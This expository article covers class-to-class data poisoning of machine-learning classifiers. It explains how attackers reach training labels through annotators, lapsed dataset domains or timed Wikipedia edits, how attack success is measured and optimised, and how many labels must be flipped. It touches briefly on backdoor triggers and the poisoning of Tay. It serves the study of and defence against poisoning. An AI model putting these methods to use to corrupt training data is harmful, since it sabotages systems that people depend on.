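# Data poisoning that makes a classifier mistake one class for another

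## Classifiers, labels and poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a machine-learning model. Some attackers want the model to perform badly in general. Others, in class-to-class poisoning, want it to make one particular mistake, such as classifying trucks as cars or a malignant tumour as benign. They prefer that the model keep working well on everything else, because people fix a model that obviously fails.

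A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. The classes are types of object for a roadside camera, diseases for a diagnostic system, and individual people in a face-recognition dataset. In radio monitoring, a class may be a device, such as a drone model with its own transmission pattern. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026), a paper on sensors that tell vehicles apart by sound, lists rare diseases and rare radio emitters among the classes that an attacker might want a classifier to miss.

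To build a classifier, a developer collects a training set, a large number of samples each paired with a label that names its class. A training algorithm, rather than a person, then uses these samples to work out rules for telling a truck from a car. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this supervised learning as minimising a loss function, a number that grows as the model's outputs depart from the labels. In outline, a neural network takes in a picture and produces a score for every class. The algorithm compares the scores with the label and adjusts the network's parameters slightly so that the labelled class would score higher on that picture next time. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times, and the developer then uses the network on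 new pictures that have no labels.

The training algorithm treats each label as correct, because it has no other information about which class a picture belongs to. If someone relabels a picture of a truck as "car", the adjustment that would have associated the truck's appearance with "truck" associates it with "car" instead. One such picture has little effect, because the correctly labelled trucks outweigh it. Enough of them shift the boundary between the two classes, and the classifier then mistakes unaltered pictures of trucks for cars.

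Label flipping changes a training sample's label but not its input. *BadLabel* (2023) traces the method to 2010, when Barreno and colleagues labeled legitimate emails "spam" to get past a spam filter. Later work also dealt mostly with simple two-class models, where the only possible error is choosing the other class. With ten classes, each input has nine possible wrong labels, so an attacker can aim for a particular one.

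The usual measure of an attack's size is the poisoning rate, the share of all training samples that are corrupted. This rate can be low even when much of one class is corrupted. If 1,000 of 10,000 training samples are trucks and the attacker relabels 500 of them, the poisoning rate is 5%, although half the trucks now have the wrong label.

### How an attacker reaches the data

The most direct way to poison labels is through the people who assign them. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, attribute this exposure to modern models needing so much data that developers automate its collection and outsource its curation. A hired annotator can flip labels without breaking into anything, since choosing labels is the job, and an insider is in much the same position. Labels often sit in plain table files, separate from the recordings or pictures they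 describe. Dahme assumes an attacker who can write to any unprotected file between the raw data and the training run. The label tables are the obvious place to start, because editing them leaves every recording untouched.

Goldblum and colleagues describe attackers outside an organisation who post corrupted material online and wait for web scrapers to collect it. It is hard to predict which pages the scrapers will visit, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways around this problem.

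One method exploits the fact that many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, so everyone who uses a list downloads the images afresh. When a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can choose which images later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would cost 60 dollars to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two very large collections of captioned web images. The other method targets datasets built from periodic copies of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could alter an article shortly before its turn. The copy would keep the edit even if a moderator undid it minutes later.

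The buyer of a lapsed domain controls the picture but not its label, which is fixed in the published list. The buyer can still create mislabelled training examples by changing the picture. If the list pairs an address with the label "car" and the new owner serves a truck, the training set gains a truck labelled "car", just as if someone had flipped the label on a picture of a truck. Three of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined contain faces, each labelled with an identity, so a swapped picture there would attach one person's name to another person's face. They found no sign that anyone was exploiting lapsed domains in this way. After receiving their warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted their suggested check, which adds a cryptographic hash of each picture to the list so that downloaders can discard any picture that doesn't match.

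The documented cases of real poisoning involve models that keep learning after release from what their users send in. Vassilev and colleagues list three. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016. Attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail spam filter in the hope of retraining it. Attackers also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects and analyses suspicious files, and the system then misclassified that family. Only the VirusTotal case comes close to class-to-class poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

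People who submit files to a malware service usually choose only the file, while antivirus signatures or some other outside process supply the label. An attacker in that position has to alter inputs whose labels remain correct, which is technically harder than flipping labels.

In federated learning, participants keep their data on their own devices and send only model updates to a server that combines them. Goldblum and colleagues point out that each participant fully controls both the samples and the labels, but only for a small share of the total data.

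### Counting the errors

To measure how well a classifier works, its developer keeps some labelled samples out of training as a test set and runs the finished model on them. Everything below assumes that the test labels are correct. An attacker who could change them as well as the training labels could make the model's errors count as correct answers.

The confusion matrix is the full record of such a test. It is a square table with one row for each true class and one column for each class that the model can assign, and each cell holds a count of test samples. Where the truck row meets the car column stands the number of trucks that the model took for cars. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. (Some authors swap the axes: Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, puts the model's assignments in the rows and the true classes in the columns.)

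Recall is the share of a class's test samples that the model classifies correctly. In the matrix, it is the diagonal cell divided by its row total. If recall for trucks is 90%, the model misclassifies 10% of the test trucks, but recall doesn't show which classes it assigns them to.

For an attacker with a particular error in mind, the fate of the tenth truck is the whole point. Call the class whose members the attacker wants misread the source class, and the wrong class to which they should go the target class. The attack success rate is then

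attack success rate = source-class test samples assigned to the target class ÷ all source-class test samples

or one off-diagonal cell divided by its row total. Papers vary in what they call these things. *SeCTIS* (2024), which concerns the exchange of threat intelligence between organisations, has "class transition misclassification rate" for the same quantity. Dahme uses the formula above but refers to the trucks, the source class, as the target class. Readers who go from one paper to the next should check which class is meant.

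A classifier would mistake some trucks for cars even without an attack, because small trucks look and sound similar to large cars. The baseline confusion is the fraction of trucks that a classifier trained on clean data labels as cars. The attacker's contribution is the attack success rate minus this baseline. An attack success rate of 30% is alarming if the baseline confusion is 1%, but close to meaningless if it is 28%, because the attack then added only 2 percentage points.

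In the source class, recall is the share of examples classified correctly, and attack success rate is the share classified as the target class. These two shares and the share assigned to other classes add up to 100%, so a high attack success rate forces recall down. Low recall does not imply a high attack success rate, however, because the errors may be scattered over all the other classes. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) reports recall separately for the source class, the target class and the remaining classes, which shows how far the damage spreads.

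Most people who buy or deploy a classifier never see any of this. They see its accuracy, the share of all test samples that it labels correctly. Accuracy depends on recall in a simple way. Write *N* for the number of test samples, *N*ᵢ for the number in class *i*, and *C*ᵢ for the number of those that the model gets right. Then

accuracy = Σ *C*ᵢ ÷ *N* = Σ (*N*ᵢ ÷ *N*) × (*C*ᵢ ÷ *N*ᵢ)

The first bracket is the class's share of the test set and the second is its recall. Overall accuracy equals the sum, over all classes, of class share times recall. The documentation for *recall_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, states the same fact: "Weighted recall is equal to accuracy."

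A fall in accuracy is therefore the sum of the falls in recall, each multiplied by the share of its class. Large damage to one class and slight damage to many can produce the same fall, and the formula does not depend on which wrong class the classifier predicted. Opitz notes that any single number computed from a confusion matrix must lose information. Accuracy loses the record of which class was mistaken for which, and that is what a class-to-class attacker cares about.

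### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose a classifier with ten classes, including truck and car, is tested on 9,000 samples, 900 from each class. When trained on clean data, it has 90% recall on every class, so it classifies 810 samples from each class correctly. For simplicity, assume the 90 errors in each class are spread evenly over the other nine classes, ten to each. Accuracy is then 90%, and the classifier's baseline rate of mistaking trucks for cars is 10 in 900, or 1.1%.

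In case A, a fault in the training data lowers recall by 8 points for every class, and the extra errors are again spread evenly. In case B, an attacker has poisoned the data so that recall for trucks falls by 80 points, and all the newly misread trucks are classified as "car". The other nine classes are unchanged.

| Classifier | True class | Assigned to truck | Assigned to car | Assigned to each of the other eight classes | Recall |
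|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Truck | 810 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Clean | Car | 10 | 810 | 10 | 90% |
| Case A | Truck | 738 | 18 | 18 | 82% |
| Case A | Car | 18 | 738 | 18 | 82% |
| Case B | Truck | 90 | 730 | 10 | 10% |
| Case B | Car | 10 | 810 | 10 | 90% |

In case A, the model has 82% accuracy on each of the ten classes, so its overall accuracy is 82%. In case B, it has 90% accuracy on nine classes and 10% on the other. Each class makes up a tenth of the test samples, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, which is also 82%. In both cases the model classifies 7,380 of the 9,000 test samples correctly. The attack success rate for trucks and cars is 2% in case A, where nobody attacked that pair, and 81% in case B.

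The first system's error rate has risen from 10% to 18% for every class, and no particular mistake is especially common. Anyone who spot-checks a few hundred results will notice the decline, whichever classes they pick. Each class gains as many misclassified samples as it loses, so the totals stay correct and the model still reports 900 trucks and 900 cars.

The second system labels buses, bicycles and cars as reliably as the first, so a spot check that includes no trucks will find nothing wrong. But about four trucks in five now pass as cars, which matters to someone who relies on the system to keep trucks off a weak bridge. The model therefore reports 180 trucks instead of 900, and 1,620 cars. Half of the vehicles it labels "car" are something else, nearly all of them trucks. That proportion depends on the test set's even mix of vehicles. On a road where cars vastly outnumber trucks, the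 misread trucks would add very little to the count of cars, and an operator would have to look at the truck count to notice the change.

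## Wanting a particular error and wanting any error

An attacker who accepts either case A or case B has more ways to succeed than one who needs case B. Poisoning researchers had little reason to separate these two attackers while they studied two-class models. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) extended the theory to models with many classes. They describe an attacker's goal with three distinctions.

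One is the kind of harm. In an integrity violation, malicious activity escapes detection while the system goes on working normally. In an availability violation, the system no longer does its normal job for legitimate users, for instance because it makes too many errors. (The framework also has privacy violations, in which an attacker extracts information about the system or its users. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, knew of no poisoning attack with that aim.)

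A second distinction is which samples the attack affects. A targeted attack affects a specific set, such as one user's samples, while an indiscriminate attack can affect any sample. Both distinctions came from earlier work. Muñoz-González and colleagues added a third, error specificity. An error-specific attacker wants a sample assigned to one particular wrong class, while an error-generic attacker will accept any wrong class.

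Class-to-class poisoning is error-specific because the attacker picks the target class. It is also targeted, in the sense that its victims are the members of the source class. Whether it violates integrity or availability depends on what the system is for. For example, a bridge operator might install a camera to keep trucks off a weak bridge. If an attack lets the driver of an overweight truck cross without setting off an alarm, and the camera still recognises cars and buses, it looks like an integrity violation. But a camera that misses four in five trucks no longer does what the operator installed it to do, so the same attack, with the same confusion matrix, is also an availability violation. Muñoz-González and colleagues accept that error-specific attacks can be of either kind. They class their own experiment, in which the attacker wants handwritten 8s read as 3s, as an availability attack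 because the attacker has no preference about the other digits.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

A poisoner can influence the model's parameters only by adding data to the training set. Muñoz-González and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the developer looks for the parameters with the lowest loss on the training set, including the poison. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poison that makes the trained model behave as desired on clean data.

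Let *D* be the clean training data, *P* the poison and *w* the model's parameters. The developer ends up with

*ŵ*(*P*) = the *w* that minimises *L*train(*D* ∪ *P*, *w*)

To judge the result, the attacker needs a validation set *V*, a collection of clean samples that play no part in the training. (An attacker who can't see the developer's data can gather similar data and train a stand-in model on it.) The error-generic attacker then solves

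choose *P* to maximise *L*(*V*, *ŵ*(*P*))

where *V* carries its true labels. The error-specific attacker makes a copy, *V*′, with the same inputs but with the labels that they would like the model to give, and solves

choose *P* to minimise *L*(*V*′, *ŵ*(*P*))

Only the labels and the direction differ. The example below uses a single picture of a truck to show how much this changes. The usual loss for such models is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. The numbers are invented, and the remaining 2% of probability in each row goes to other classes.

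| Model | Truck | Car | Bus | Loss on the true label, "truck" | Loss on the attacker's label, "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 5% | 3% | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| Poisoned, version 1 | 10% | 5% | 83% | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Poisoned, version 2 | 10% | 85% | 3% | 2.30 | 0.16 |

The two poisoned models are equally good for the error-generic attacker, since both lower the probability of "truck" to 10%. The error-specific attacker gains nothing from version 1, which classifies the truck as a bus.

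The labels in *V*′ also affect whether the attack damages other classes. Suppose the attacker relabels the trucks in *V*′ as cars and leaves every other sample with its true label. Poison that makes the model misclassify buses then raises the loss on *V*′, which the attacker is trying to minimize. Muñoz-González and colleagues recommend this labelling for an attacker who wants normal operation to continue. It discourages damage to other classes but does not rule it out, because a large enough drop in the loss on trucks can outweigh a small rise in the loss on buses. If *V*′ contains only relabelled trucks, the objective does not penalize errors on buses.

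Solving the problem takes a lot of computation. To improve a poisoned sample, the attacker has to know how a small change to it would alter the finished model, and testing each change directly would require retraining the model. Earlier attacks avoided this with an equation that holds once training has reached its minimum. That approach suited simple models, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and neural network training usually stops short of an exact minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead train for a fixed number of steps, then trace those steps backwards to work out how the poisoned sample influenced each one. They optimise one sample at a time and keep its label fixed. An attacker who wants a specific error can use the same procedure but move the sample downhill on *V*′ instead of uphill on *V*.

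Plain label flipping is the easier alternative, but the attacker still has to choose which labels to flip. According to Cinà and colleagues, random flips can do far less damage than the best possible choice, but finding that choice is computationally intractable, so researchers approximate it.

### Making 8s into 3s

Muñoz-González and colleagues tried both objectives on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their classifier was a multiclass logistic regression, which scores each digit using a weighted sum of the image's 784 pixel values. They trained it on 1,000 images and averaged the results of each experiment over ten random splits of the data.

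For the generic attack, they added up to 60 poisoned images. Each began as a copy of a random training image with a random wrong label, and the algorithm then altered its pixels. The error rate on 8,000 test images almost doubled, even though poison made up less than 6% of the training set. Random label flips raised it much less. The damage spread over all ten digits to a similar degree, so the result was close to case A, although some digits, like 5, were easier to poison than others.

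The specific attacker wanted 8s read as 3s. This time the researchers added up to 40 images, all starting as copies of 3s and 8s with the two labels swapped. With less than 4% of the data poisoned, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%. The error rate on 3s rose slightly, and the other digits were not much affected. If 8s make up about a tenth of the test images, a 30-point rise in their error rate raises the overall error rate by only about 3 points.

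The classifier still recognised the other digits well, even though the attacker's validation set contained only 8s labelled as 3s, so nothing in the objective preserved accuracy on the others. This is probably because all the poison was made from 3s and 8s. An attacker who can't use a more careful objective may therefore still leave the other classes largely unaffected, but this result comes from one pair of digits and one very simple model.

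It is harder to tell whether the attack achieved what a class-to-class attacker wants. Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude from the change in the confusion matrix that most of the 8s were misread as 3s. Since about half of the 8s were still classified correctly, this can only be true of the errors, and most naturally of the errors that the attack added. On that reading, 8s misread as 3s account for more than 15 of the 30 percentage points of error that the attack added. The attack success rate, including baseline confusion, is therefore between 15% and 50%.

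Even a 50% rate of 8s classified as 3s would not be a consistent mapping from one class to the other. The errors would not be quite random either, because a trained logistic regression always gives the same picture the same answer. It would always misclassify some 8s and never misclassify others. This may be enough for someone who wants to distort a total, such as the number of 8s in a batch of forms. Someone who needs a particular 8 to pass as a 3 has to find out whether the model misclassifies it, and might need to write it differently.

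The attack was much less effective against neural networks. The researchers tested a small convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. They added ten poisoned images, made under the generic objective, to 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. The network's error rate barely changed, while the logistic regression's rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% under random flips. Poison made for the logistic regression had no effect on the network, and poison made for the network affected the logistic regression no more than random flips did. An attacker would therefore have to know roughly what kind of model the developer will train.

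This test used ten images, less than 1% of the training set, and Muñoz-González and colleagues call it a proof of concept that leaves open how secure deep networks are. It also provides little evidence about specific errors, because they did not try the 8-to-3 objective on the network.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

With only two classes, specific and generic errors are largely the same, because making the true label less probable always makes the one wrong label more probable. Muñoz-González and colleagues call specific errors "a plausible scenario only for multiclass problems", and they ran only the generic attack in their two-class experiments. The error rates of two linear spam filters reached 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data.

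A spammer would still care which emails made up that 30%. Letting spam through and blocking legitimate mail are different errors that benefit different people, and an attacker can favor one by choosing which of the two classes gets misclassified. In a 2008 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, Nelson and colleagues put long runs of words from legitimate emails into spam so that the retrained filter would block more legitimate mail. It is reasonable to call this class-to-class poisoning because every intended error was legitimate mail classified as spam, although with only two classes, choosing the source class also settles the target class.

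Suppose instead that an attacker wants every vehicle classified as a car. This is an indiscriminate attack meant to cause a specific error, a combination that Muñoz-González and colleagues explicitly allow. In the ten-class example, it means nine class-to-class attacks, one from each of the other classes. If they all succeeded, the model would label everything a car, and accuracy would fall to 10%, which would certainly be noticed.

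At the other extreme, an attacker wants the model to misread one photograph of a truck. They may well want a particular wrong label, but they don't need any other truck to be misread, so this is a different attack. In a test set with 900 trucks, complete success would raise the attack success rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. Cinà and colleagues note that attacks designed for specific test samples are not expected to carry over to other samples, even of the same class. Most later methods for crafting poisoned inputs target specific samples, so a high success rate in a paper about them can mean that the attack worked on most of the images the researchers targeted one at a time, not that the model misread most of a class.

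Face recognition seems to blur this boundary, because each class is one person. An attack that makes the system mistake Alice for Bob targets both an individual and an entire class. It still differs from an attack on one photograph, because the attacker wants the system to misclassify future pictures of Alice. The same error can be either kind of violation, depending on who Alice is. She gets past the guards if she is on a watch list and Bob is not, but she can't get in if she works in the building and Bob has been banned from it. With 1,000 people equally represented in the test set, misclassifying every picture of Alice would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

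An attacker may also target only part of a class, such as fire engines among the trucks. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines a subpopulation as a set of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance. It judges an attack by its target damage, the harm to the classifier's performance on this group, and its collateral damage, the harm to its performance on all other inputs. The attack has to work on new members of the group, unlike an attack on a known photograph. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes this as targeting a distribution rather than isolated points.

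Jagielski and colleagues had much more success with neural networks than the ten-image experiment did. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 126 poisoned samples produced a 74% error rate in one subpopulation, while accuracy outside it stayed similar to that of the clean model. On UTKFace, a dataset of faces, 29 samples raised the error in one subpopulation by 50%. Both figures count any wrong label as an error. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) defines the goal as raising a group's error rate or obtaining a particular output for it, which covers both kinds of attacker.

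If all members of the group belong to one class and the attacker wants one wrong label for them, this is class-to-class poisoning on a smaller scale, and the attack success rate should count only the group. Measuring it over the whole class would make the attack look weak. If fire engines are 5% of the trucks and the model classifies every one as a car, the attack success rate for trucks rises by no more than 5 percentage points. A whole class can be a subpopulation if its members resemble one another closely enough. Other groups, such as all vehicles photographed at night, include members of several classes, so they have no single source class.

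Trigger attacks, also known as backdoor attacks, fall outside the definition. The attacker adds a mark, such as a small patch of pixels, to some training images and labels those images "car". The trained model then mistakes a truck with the mark for a car but still recognises ordinary trucks. In the terms of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker wants to leave the unmodified data alone, and the damage is confined to inputs with the mark. The attacker therefore has to alter inputs after training as well. A confusion matrix made from clean test samples shows class-to-class poisoning but not a trigger attack. The distinction is less clear when the mark is an everyday object. Vassilev and colleagues mention work by Wenger and colleagues that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. When people wear sunglasses for their own reasons, the trigger attack becomes an attack on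 a subgroup.

### Three meanings of "targeted"

Much of the literature sorts attacks by whether they are "targeted", but authors use the word in incompatible ways. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that older work used it for an attack on chosen victims, while Papernot and colleagues, in a 2016 paper on inputs altered after training, used it for an attack with a chosen wrong label. They kept the older meaning and coined "error specificity" for the newer one. Biggio and Roli (2017) give the same warning about the word in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade.

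It did not settle the matter. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, again call an attack targeted when altered test inputs lead the model to a class of the attacker's choosing. Meanwhile, research on poisoning moved towards a third, narrower meaning, in which the attacker has a few particular inputs in mind before training begins. Jagielski and colleagues define targeted attacks by a small, fixed set of samples, and *Understanding Variation* speaks of "a particular known input". The same attack can be targeted in one of these senses and not in another:

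| Attack | Chosen victims | Chosen wrong label | A few inputs known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trucks read as cars | Yes | Yes | No |
| All trucks misread, with any wrong label | Yes | No | No |
| Every vehicle read as a car | No | Yes | No |
| One photograph misread, with any wrong label | Yes | No | Yes |

The narrow meaning causes the most trouble for class-to-class poisoning, because it leaves the attack without a category of its own. The 2017 framework classified attacks separately by the harm, the victims and the wrong label. Cinà and colleagues keep all three definitions but sort attacks into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning, and they tie indiscriminate attacks to availability and targeted ones to integrity. Their example of an indiscriminate attack is a street-sign classifier poisoned to mistake stop signs for speed limits. This attack makes the classifier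 misread one class as another, but they group it with attacks that aim to lower accuracy in general. *Fragile Giants* complicates the categories further by treating backdoor attacks as an example of targeted ones.

The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology follows Cinà and colleagues. In it, Vassilev and colleagues describe availability poisoning as indiscriminate damage to the model on all samples, and targeted poisoning as a change to its predictions on "a small number of targeted samples". An attack on a whole class fits neither description, and they do not classify attacks by error specificity. Class-to-class poisoning does fit well under their definition of an integrity violation, which covers any attack that makes a system's predictions match the attacker's objective. They also place subpopulation attacks under targeted poisoning, although they note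 that these work on an entire group and not only on samples picked in advance. By that precedent, an attack on a class also belongs under targeted poisoning.

The advice for dealing with an attack depends on how the attack is classified. Vassilev and colleagues say that developers can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring performance measures such as accuracy, because it lowers them a great deal. They call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. A developer who classified an attack that makes stop signs read as speed limits as availability poisoning would conclude that monitoring can usually detect it, but that may not be true when the attacker has damaged only one class out of many.

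Vassilev and colleagues discuss label flipping under both availability attacks and targeted attacks. They say that it may take a large percentage of poisoned samples in an availability attack. For targeted attacks they call it simple and effective, since the attacker inserts "several poisoned samples with the target label" and the model learns the wrong label. They say this is why most research on targeted poisoning assumes an attacker who can't change labels. Several samples may well be enough to change how the model classifies one photograph, but probably not how it classifies trucks in general.

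## How many training labels must be corrupted

A few wrong labels will not make a classifier mistake trucks for cars, because most of the truck labels are right. The number needed depends on how much trucks and cars resemble each other, and it is easiest to calculate for one kind of truck at a time. Some training samples look so much like a certain delivery truck that the classifier has to treat them all alike. Most of them are labeled "truck", but a few may be large vans labeled "car". Before the attack, *p*ₛ is the share of these samples in the source class (trucks), and *p*ₜ is the share in the target class (cars). A classifier that makes as few errors as possible on these samples will assign them all to the class with the larger share.

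The attacker now relabels a fraction *q* of the source class as the target class and picks the samples at random. This *q* is the flip fraction. Random picking hits delivery trucks about as often as other trucks, so the source class keeps (1 − *q*)*p*ₛ of these samples and the target class has *p*ₜ + *q* *p*ₛ. The target class wins when

*p*ₜ + *q* *p*ₛ > (1 − *q*) *p*ₛ

which is the same as

*q* > (1 − *p*ₜ ÷ *p*ₛ) ÷ 2

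If no car looks like this truck, *p*ₜ is 0 and the attacker has to flip the labels of more than half the class. If cars already make up 40% of the lookalikes, flipping a sixth of the class is enough.

Some attackers can add samples but can't change existing labels, such as those who post pictures online for scrapers to collect. If they add *r* mislabelled trucks for each truck in the training set, the target class wins when *p*ₜ + *r* *p*ₛ > *p*ₛ, or *r* > 1 − *p*ₜ ÷ *p*ₛ. This threshold is twice the fraction of labels they would need to flip, because a flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, while an addition only adds a wrong one. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider adding samples the more realistic threat, since changing existing data means getting into the developer's database, unless the attacker is a hired annotator.

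The table applies both formulas to a training set of 50,000 samples in ten equal classes, so the source class has 5,000. The numbers are break-even points, which the attacker must exceed.

| Source and target shares among lookalikes | Flip fraction | Flips | Poisoning rate | Samples to add instead | Share of the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 50% | 2,500 | 5.0% | 5,000 | 9.1% |
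| 0.8 and 0.2 | 37.5% | 1,875 | 3.75% | 3,750 | 7.0% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 16.7% | 833 | 1.7% | 1,667 | 3.2% |

(Lu and colleagues measure the attacker's budget against the clean training set, so they would call 5,000 added samples 10%.)

A third class can complicate this. Suppose that 40% of the lookalikes are labeled as trucks, 35% as buses and 25% as cars, and the attacker relabels trucks as cars. Once just over an eighth of the trucks have been relabeled, buses are the largest group, and the classifier calls all these vehicles buses. That is enough for an attacker who will accept any error, but one who needs trucks read as cars must relabel just over a quarter of them, which makes cars the largest group.

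The direction of the flips matters much more. Suppose the attacker gives each flipped truck one of the nine wrong labels at random. In a well-separated class, each wrong label then receives a ninth of the flips, so none becomes more common than "truck" until the attacker has flipped 90% of the class. If the attacker relabels every flipped truck as "car", the threshold falls to 50%.

### Why the poisoning rate misleads

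If the source class has only 200 of the 50,000 samples but still looks unlike any other class, the attacker again needs a flip fraction of 50%. That is 100 labels, or 0.2% of the dataset. The same attack on a class of 5,000 samples corrupts 5% of the dataset. The poisoning rate is the flip fraction times the source class's share of the dataset, so it is 25 times higher for the larger class, which has 25 times as many samples.

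The same poisoning rate can also mean different flip fractions. A poisoning rate of 1% means 500 flipped labels. In a class of 5,000, that is a flip fraction of 10%, which is too low to make the classifier mislabel even the most ambiguous trucks in the table. The rare class has fewer than 500 samples to flip. A paper that gives only the poisoning rate therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the attack's strength, for which the flip fraction is more useful.

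The formula covers one kind of truck, but a class contains many. The attack success rate at a given flip fraction is the share of source-class test samples whose lookalikes are now mostly labeled as the target class. Suppose that 60% of trucks are typical (shares of 1.0 and 0.0), 25% are somewhat car-like (0.8 and 0.2), and 15% are very car-like (0.6 and 0.4). With random flips, the attack success rate stays at zero until the flip fraction reaches 16.7%, then jumps to 15%. It jumps again to 40% at a flip fraction of 37.5%, and to 100% at 50%. Real classes have many more than three kinds of member, so the increase would be smoother. For a well-separated class, the attack success rate would still stay near zero until about half the labels are wrong, then rise sharply.

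This rests on three assumptions, none of which holds in general: the attacker flips labels at random within the class, the classifier follows the majority label among similar samples, and it doesn't memorise individual samples.

### Flips the attacker chooses

To reach an attack success rate of 40% in the mixed class above, an attacker who flips labels at random has to flip 1,875, and more than half of these fall on typical trucks, where they change nothing. An attacker who can look at the data could reach the same rate with 594 flips, less than a third as many, by flipping the labels of only 469 of the 1,250 somewhat car-like trucks (37.5%) and 125 of the 750 very car-like ones (a sixth). Choosing doesn't help with typical trucks, because each group of lookalikes still needs a majority of wrong labels.

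Goldblum and colleagues trace the comparison between random and chosen label flips to 2011 work by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Chosen flips could poison these models even when the developer used a training method designed to withstand bad labels. Later work found effective choices of labels to flip for several kinds of linear model that the attacker could not inspect.

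*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the attacker more choice, because the attacker can select different labels to flip at every training step. Each step updates the model using one batch of samples. The attacker controls the labels of a fraction *k* of the batch and may flip a fraction *b* of those, so at most *k* × *b* of the batch is mislabeled. The attacker can also see the model's current parameters.

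El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi define two goals for this attacker. In the untargeted version, the attacker wants the update to point as far away as possible from the one that clean labels would have produced. In the targeted version, the attacker wants each update to move the model towards a particular set of parameters. "Targeted" here refers to the parameters of the whole model, not to a chosen victim or a chosen wrong label. An attacker who wants trucks classified as cars could still use the targeted version by training their own model on data in which every truck is labelled "car", then steering the developer's model towards the same parameters.

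For both goals, the attacker finds the wrong label that would help most on each sample, ranks the samples by how much that flip would help, and flips as many from the top as the budget allows. In the untargeted version, the best wrong label is the class whose score for that sample would fall most under the clean update. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other selection does better in a single step if the model is a logistic regression and the server averages what the participants send.

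Their multi-class experiments used the untargeted version on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with logistic regression and a small two-layer neural network. The chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and flipping 5% of the labels per step was enough to do noticeable harm. Using only the digits 0 and 1, they also compared attackers with the same budget but access to different numbers of labels. An attacker with access to many labels who flipped a few of them often did more damage than one with access to few labels who flipped most of them. This supports the view that much of the attacker's power comes from having samples to choose from. They measured only accuracy, though, so the results are little evidence about class-to-class poisoning.

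Their 5% is also not comparable with the 5% in the table above. Someone who edits a label file flips 2,500 of 50,000 labels once, and those samples stay mislabeled throughout training. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker starts from clean labels at each step, so a truck labeled "car" in one pass through the data may be labeled "truck" again in the next, while the attacker flips other labels. They trained for 200 passes, so flipping 5% of the labels at each step would come to 500,000 label changes, an average of ten per sample. The share of samples that were ever mislabeled could be anything from 5% to 100%.

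The attacker can also respond to what the model has learned so far, whereas someone who edits a file beforehand has to guess what it will learn. A budget per step therefore fits an attacker who takes part in the training or controls the labelling software while it runs. It would overstate what an annotator can do by corrupting the same percentage of labels.

### Classifiers that don't follow the majority

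A recent experiment with random label flips is a good test of the second premise. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three older types of classifier on 8,000 images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of images of ten kinds of clothing. They picked 5%, 10% or 20% of all training samples at random and gave each a random wrong label. Researchers who study accidental mislabelling call this symmetric noise. They call flips from one class to one other class pair noise, which is a form of asymmetric noise.

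Symmetric noise at these levels should not harm a classifier that gives each image the most common label among similar training images. The noise changes the same fraction of labels in every class and spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes, so the most common label in any group of similar images stays the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. At a rate of 20%, about 160 of the 800 images of each digit have a wrong label, but only about 18 have any particular wrong label.

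| Classifier | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 20% flipped | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 84.6% | 84.4% |

The random forest behaved almost exactly as the majority rule predicts, with its accuracy falling by less than one percentage point. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, here 100, each of which sorts images into small groups through a series of tests on their pixels. Khan and Abusaqer tested on 2,000 images and used one random seed, so a drop that small could be chance.

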